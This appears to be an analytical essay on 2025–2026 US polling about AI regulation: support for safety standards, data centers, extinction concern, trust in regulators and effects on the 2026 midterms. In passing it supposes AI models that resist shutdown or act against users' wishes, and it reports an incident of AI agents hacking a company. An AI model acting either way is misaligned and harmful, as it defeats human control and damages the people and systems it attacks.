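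The 78% support for standards probably overstates how firmly people want them, because the no-regulation option placed all responsibility for illegal activity on users. Few opponents of new AI laws would describe their own position that way. When the alternative was voluntary review or company-led standards, which is closer to what the industry proposes, support for the stricter option fell to between 62% and 65%, still a large majority.

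The institute ran similar tests for data centers, the warehouses of computers that run AI. Among likely voters, 57% preferred a ban on local data centers to having them without AI rules, but only 38% preferred a ban to having them with guardrails. The guardrails included worker retraining as well as safety requirements, so the 19-point drop doesn't show the effect of safety rules alone.

The report also says that 72% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans accept a local data center with guardrails. Only 47% of all voters chose a regulated center over a ban, so those figures must come from the question in which voters chose between a regulated and an unregulated center and could not reject both.

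The survey's highest totals came from statements that people could agree or disagree with. For example, 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 82% agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it. This format tends to raise totals, and the off-switch statement didn't mention a cost or say how the switch would work. The institute did give less weight to people who failed its attention checks.

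Support seems steadier when people consider a specific procedure. A formal review before release had 65% support when the institute asked about it alone, and 68% when it compared the review to the one for new drugs and offered a lighter approach as the alternative.

Competition with China is a harder test of support for regulation because it gives people a reason to want faster AI development. *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that 81% of Quinnipiac's respondents put safety before innovation and 69% thought it important to stay ahead of China. At least half must therefore have held both views, but Quinnipiac didn't make them choose. Fox News did ask voters to choose, and about eight in ten preferred careful development, while two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say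 go slow on AI development*). But "careful" is an appealing word, and a voter could choose it without accepting that China might take the lead.

### Why supporters don't have to expect extinction

Far more people support safety standards than say extinction is likely, so many supporters must have other reasons. If b% of people hold a belief and s% support a policy, the percentage who do both is at least b + s − 100 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of b and s.

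In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters said extinction was likely, while 86% of respondents to Quinnipiac's poll supported standards. If we combine these figures, at least 13% of people think extinction is likely and support standards. But at least 59% (86 − 27) support standards without thinking extinction is likely, and they make up more than two-thirds of all supporters. The polls covered different populations a few months apart, but those differences could hardly close such a large gap.

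Quinnipiac asked the same people both questions, which allows a cleaner comparison. It found that 73% were concerned about human survival and 86% supported standards. Even if everyone who was concerned supported standards, the other 13 points of support must have come from the 27% who weren't concerned or gave no answer. At least 48% of that group (13/27) therefore supported standards.

The totals are much less informative about support for stopping AI. Anywhere from none to all of the 30% who wanted companies to stop building powerful systems could be among the 38% who were very concerned about human survival.

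People can also support standards because they fear extinction while thinking it unlikely. Suppose a policy costs C and removes a fraction e of the risk of a disaster with severity S. If P is the chance of the disaster without the policy, the policy is worthwhile when P × e × S is greater than C, or when

P > C / (e × S)

A policy that costs less is worthwhile at a lower chance of disaster. Someone might think that stopping AI would cost twenty times as much as safety standards but remove five times as much of the risk. The chance of disaster would then have to be four times as high to justify stopping, so if standards are worthwhile above 1%, stopping is worthwhile above 4%. If this person puts the chance of extinction at 2%, they should support standards, oppose stopping and tell a pollster that extinction is unlikely.

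If people reason roughly like this, their estimates of how likely catastrophe is should predict support for stopping AI development better than support for standards. Nearly everyone may already think catastrophe is likely enough to justify standards, in which case raising someone's estimate from 5% to 50% would not affect their support for standards.

The Future of Life Institute's survey offers some evidence that severity matters to people. Of the reasons it listed for not developing advanced AI, respondents most supported those about human extinction or enfeeblement and the concentration of power. A person can consider extinction the best reason for caution because it would be so terrible, even if they think it improbable. However, the institute chose the reasons, and some respondents might not have thought of extinction on their own.

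### Fear of people and fear of machines

Many Americans may want regulation mainly because they distrust other people. In Quinnipiac's poll, 52% of respondents worried more about misuse by humans and 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents. Since 86% of the public supported safety standards, at least 53% (86 − 33) supported them without autonomous AI being their greater concern.

Misuse could mean anything from faked videos to an engineered pandemic, so the question doesn't show how severe a harm people had in mind. Some misuse is already happening, so a person can want rules against it without having an opinion about when AGI will arrive.

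People who worry more about misuse can still want protection from AI that acts on its own. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, far more than the 33% who were more concerned about autonomous AI than about misuse. People may also support "human control" for other reasons, such as wanting a person to make decisions about hiring or medical care.

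A pollster could separate fear of misuse from fear of autonomous AI by asking about policies that address only one of them. Checks on who may use a powerful model would reduce misuse but do little about a model that acts against its users' wishes. Tests of whether a model resists shutdown would help with that second risk but do little about misuse, because an off switch doesn't help if the person who controls it is causing the harm. If the two fears lead to different policy views, people who worry more about autonomous AI should be the strongest supporters of shutdown tests.

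### Do more pessimistic people want more regulation?

People who expect AI to have worse effects are more likely to want regulation. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), 65% of 1,330 adult citizens surveyed in February and March 2026 thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

| Expected effect of AI on the US over ten years | Share of adults | Think the government has done too little |
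|---|---|---|
| Very negative | 22% | 83% |
| Equally positive and negative | 32% | 57% |
| Very positive | 7% | 43% |

People who expected a very negative effect account for about 18 of the 65 percentage points of support for more regulation (0.22 × 83). Another 20% of adults expected a somewhat negative effect. Even if all of them wanted more regulation, the two groups together would account for about 38 points. So at least two-fifths of the support came from people who didn't expect AI's overall effect to be negative.

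Party probably doesn't explain the whole pattern. In the same survey, 77% of Democrats, 72% of independents and 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little. If only party mattered, the gap between pessimists and optimists could not exceed 24 points (77 − 53), even if all the pessimists were Democrats and all the optimists Republicans. The actual gap was 40 points, though its margin of error is about 14 points because so few people expected a very positive effect.

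Pessimism about AI may not cause the demand for regulation. A person might expect bad effects because the government has done so little, and would become more optimistic if Congress passed a law. Distrust of technology companies could also cause both pessimism and support for regulation. And the Annenberg question covers every effect of AI within ten years, including those on jobs and electricity bills, so it can't show whether likelihood, timing or severity matters most to that support.

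The experiments described earlier provide only limited evidence on whether these beliefs cause people to support regulation. Giving people nearer dates for job losses didn't significantly change their support for policies. A negative news article slightly raised support for federal regulation. Neither experiment concerned extinction.

Age differences suggest that general unease about AI may predict policy views better than fear of extinction does. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 73% of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those aged 18 to 34. Only 50% of the younger group preferred required review to voluntary review, compared with 65% of all voters. But YouGov's spring 2026 poll found that adults under 30 and those aged 65 and over were about equally concerned about AI ending humanity. If that fear were the main reason people want regulation,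 younger voters should support it about as much as everyone else. This comparison is only suggestive because it relies on two polls with slightly different age groups.

A survey could test this directly by asking each person for the chance of an AI catastrophe, its date and its severity, along with their general opinion of AI. An analyst could then fit the equation

support = a + b × log P + c × T + d × S + g × G

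where P is the likelihood a person gives, T the number of years until they expect the disaster, S its severity and G their general opinion of AI. The coefficient b shows how support differs between people who give different likelihoods but the same answers to the other questions.

Even this equation could mislead, because many people's percentages are partly guesswork, and random error makes a belief look less important than it is. If likelihood were the only predictor and half the variation in log P were noise, the estimate of b would be about half its true size. General opinion of AI could appear to matter more simply because it is easier to measure accurately. It could also result from believing that AI is dangerous, and then controlling for it would hide part of the effect of likelihood. A framing experiment that changes one belief at a time avoids most of these problems.

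### Whom people trust to regulate

Many people who want regulation doubt that the government can do it well. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) reports that 44% of adults trusted the US to regulate AI effectively, while 47% had little or no trust. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to trust the US to do this (54% to 36%). Democrats trusted the European Union more than the US.

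Democrats want more AI regulation than Republicans do, but they have less trust in the federal government to regulate it. Pew ran its survey in March 2025, soon after Donald Trump returned to office, so many Democrats may have been judging his administration rather than government in general. But the distrust isn't only about Trump. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 63% of registered voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, and that this view had been largely consistent since 2023, when Joe Biden was president. However, the total could have stayed the same while Democrats lost trust and Republicans gained it.

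People may still prefer government rules because they trust AI companies even less. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. In Gallup's survey, 54% thought the government should write rules for AI companies and 53% thought the companies should write shared rules, but only 16% would let each company make its own. A larger share, 72%, wanted independent experts to run safety tests before companies release their systems.

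Neither party has a clear advantage on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle it, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither, according to Labow. Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight issues better than Trump. On AI regulation, 24% said she would have done about the same, a higher share than on any other issue.

Democrats and Republicans disagree about regulation on some questions but not others. AP-NORC found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, but similar shares of both wanted the government to prioritise human control. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, an essay from May 2026, argues that the parties agree on broad questions about AI but disagree more as the questions become more specific, with Democrats favouring more intervention on economic issues.

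The AI Policy Institute's results fit that claim only partly. Its questions about safety rules were fairly specific, yet 64% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans supported formal review before release. The largest gap was 11 points, on export controls, which Republicans supported more. The subject of a rule may therefore matter as much as how specific it is. The survey also came before September 2026, when YouGov found a much wider gap between liberals and conservatives in concern about extinction, and it was done before most voters had heard party leaders argue over particular bills.

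### Why so few people make AI a priority

Belief in extinction can be only weakly related to political priorities. In The Argument's poll, 25% of all voters called extinction likely but did not put AI among their top two issues, while only about 2% called it likely and put AI in their top two.

| | Put AI in their top two issues | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call extinction likely | 2% | 25% | 27% |
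| Do not | 4% | 69% | 73% |
| Total | 6% | 94% | 100% |

About 7% of voters who thought AI was likely to cause human extinction made AI a priority (2/27), compared with about 5% of other voters (4/73). Rounding makes both figures uncertain, and the first could be anywhere from 4% to 11%. Even so, roughly nine in ten voters who thought extinction was likely considered at least two other issues more important.

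Voters who call extinction from AI likely but don't prioritise AI may not have meant their answer, since many people seem to have no stable belief about extinction. A panel survey could check this by asking the same voters again a month later. If unstable beliefs explain the gap, those who still call extinction likely should be more inclined to prioritise AI than those who change their answer.

Expecting extinction to be far off would also explain the gap. The Argument's published result has no time horizon, so someone who expects extinction in two hundred years could sincerely call it likely and still vote based on grocery prices. If timing explains the gap, people who expect extinction within ten years should rank AI much higher than people who expect it after 2100. If the two groups rank it about the same, timing is not the reason.

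Some voters may believe AI is dangerous without believing that voting would reduce the danger. The value of voting on an issue depends on both the stakes and how much the parties differ, and 39% of adults trust neither party on AI. A voter who sees no difference between two candidates on AI has good reason to choose between them on another issue, such as health care. If this explanation is right, AI will matter more to voters when candidates take opposing positions on it, even if nobody becomes more afraid.

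Opinion could also change quickly after an incident. Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, compares AI to abortion. Overturning *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, was unpopular in advance, but polls didn't show how much it would hurt Republicans until it happened. Jain's colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs fears it would take a crisis to make AI a priority. The Argument also found that voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which it describes as the most exposed to AI, so people may demand action once they see the effects nearby.

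*The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* predicts a real backlash if unemployment rises by at least two percentage points and the public clearly blames AI, though it calls the threshold arbitrary. Job losses give people a personal reason to care, whereas a warning about extinction may not. If extinction did begin, voters might not have another election in which to respond.

The events of 2026 were a modest test of whether an incident can change priorities. According to Claims Journal, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents hacked the company Hugging Face in July, and that attack and other security breaches added to fears of a catastrophe. AI researchers issued their warnings in September, yet AI remained a low priority in November. The incidents may have been too small to change priorities, since a stolen database is much less frightening than a disaster that kills thousands.

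AI also has to compete with other issues to be voters' top concern. PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026) reports that about four in ten midterm voters called the economy the most important issue facing the country and about three in ten chose the state of democracy, which left about 30% for all other issues combined. AI could therefore become much more important to voters without many of them ranking it first.

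### Did AI change votes in November 2026?

Very few midterm voters based their vote mainly on AI, but opposition to data centers may have affected some races. In *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, Mills (2026) reports that the Republican polling firm Cygnal found AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1%. But when Cygnal asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on, voters placed AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies.

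CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters in exit polls, though not the most important issue. This is compatible with the earlier result because a voter can have several major factors but only one main reason. Pollsters can therefore get a higher or lower number by choosing which of the two to ask about.

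Voters can call an issue a major factor even if it didn't change their vote. CBS News found that most opponents of data centers backed Democrats, but many would have voted for Democrats anyway. Most Republicans also opposed a new data center in their area, but they still voted mostly for Republican candidates.

Chow (2026) gives the issue more weight, arguing in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centers helped Democrats in key races. Even if the issue was a main reason for only 1% of votes, it could matter in a close race. If that 1% had switched from the Republican to the Democrat, the margin would have moved by two points.

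Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most Republicans backed by the AI industry's super PACs lost. (A super PAC is a committee that can spend unlimited money on an election but can't coordinate with a candidate.) Public First, which supports AI regulation, called the results a crushing blow to the industry's efforts. But Democrats won control of Congress, so Republicans in competitive races were likely to lose for reasons unrelated to AI. A fairer comparison would match each of these candidates with a Republican in a similar district who had no such backing.

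The clearest results came from local ballot measures, where people could vote on data centers directly. Mills reports that the side opposing development won 40 of 41 contests. This supports the idea that AI has little influence on candidate elections partly because candidates offer no clear choice. But the opponents may have had little interest in AI itself. Claims Journal attributes much of the backlash against data centers to rising electricity prices, and people can also oppose a data center because of its noise without fearing AI.

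None of these results isolates voters who expect a catastrophe. An exit poll could identify them by asking how likely people think an AI disaster is, and could also ask how they voted in the previous election. If those who called it likely switched parties no more often than others with the same voting history, their belief probably had little effect on their vote. But if both candidates had the same position on AI, we would expect that result even from people convinced of the danger.
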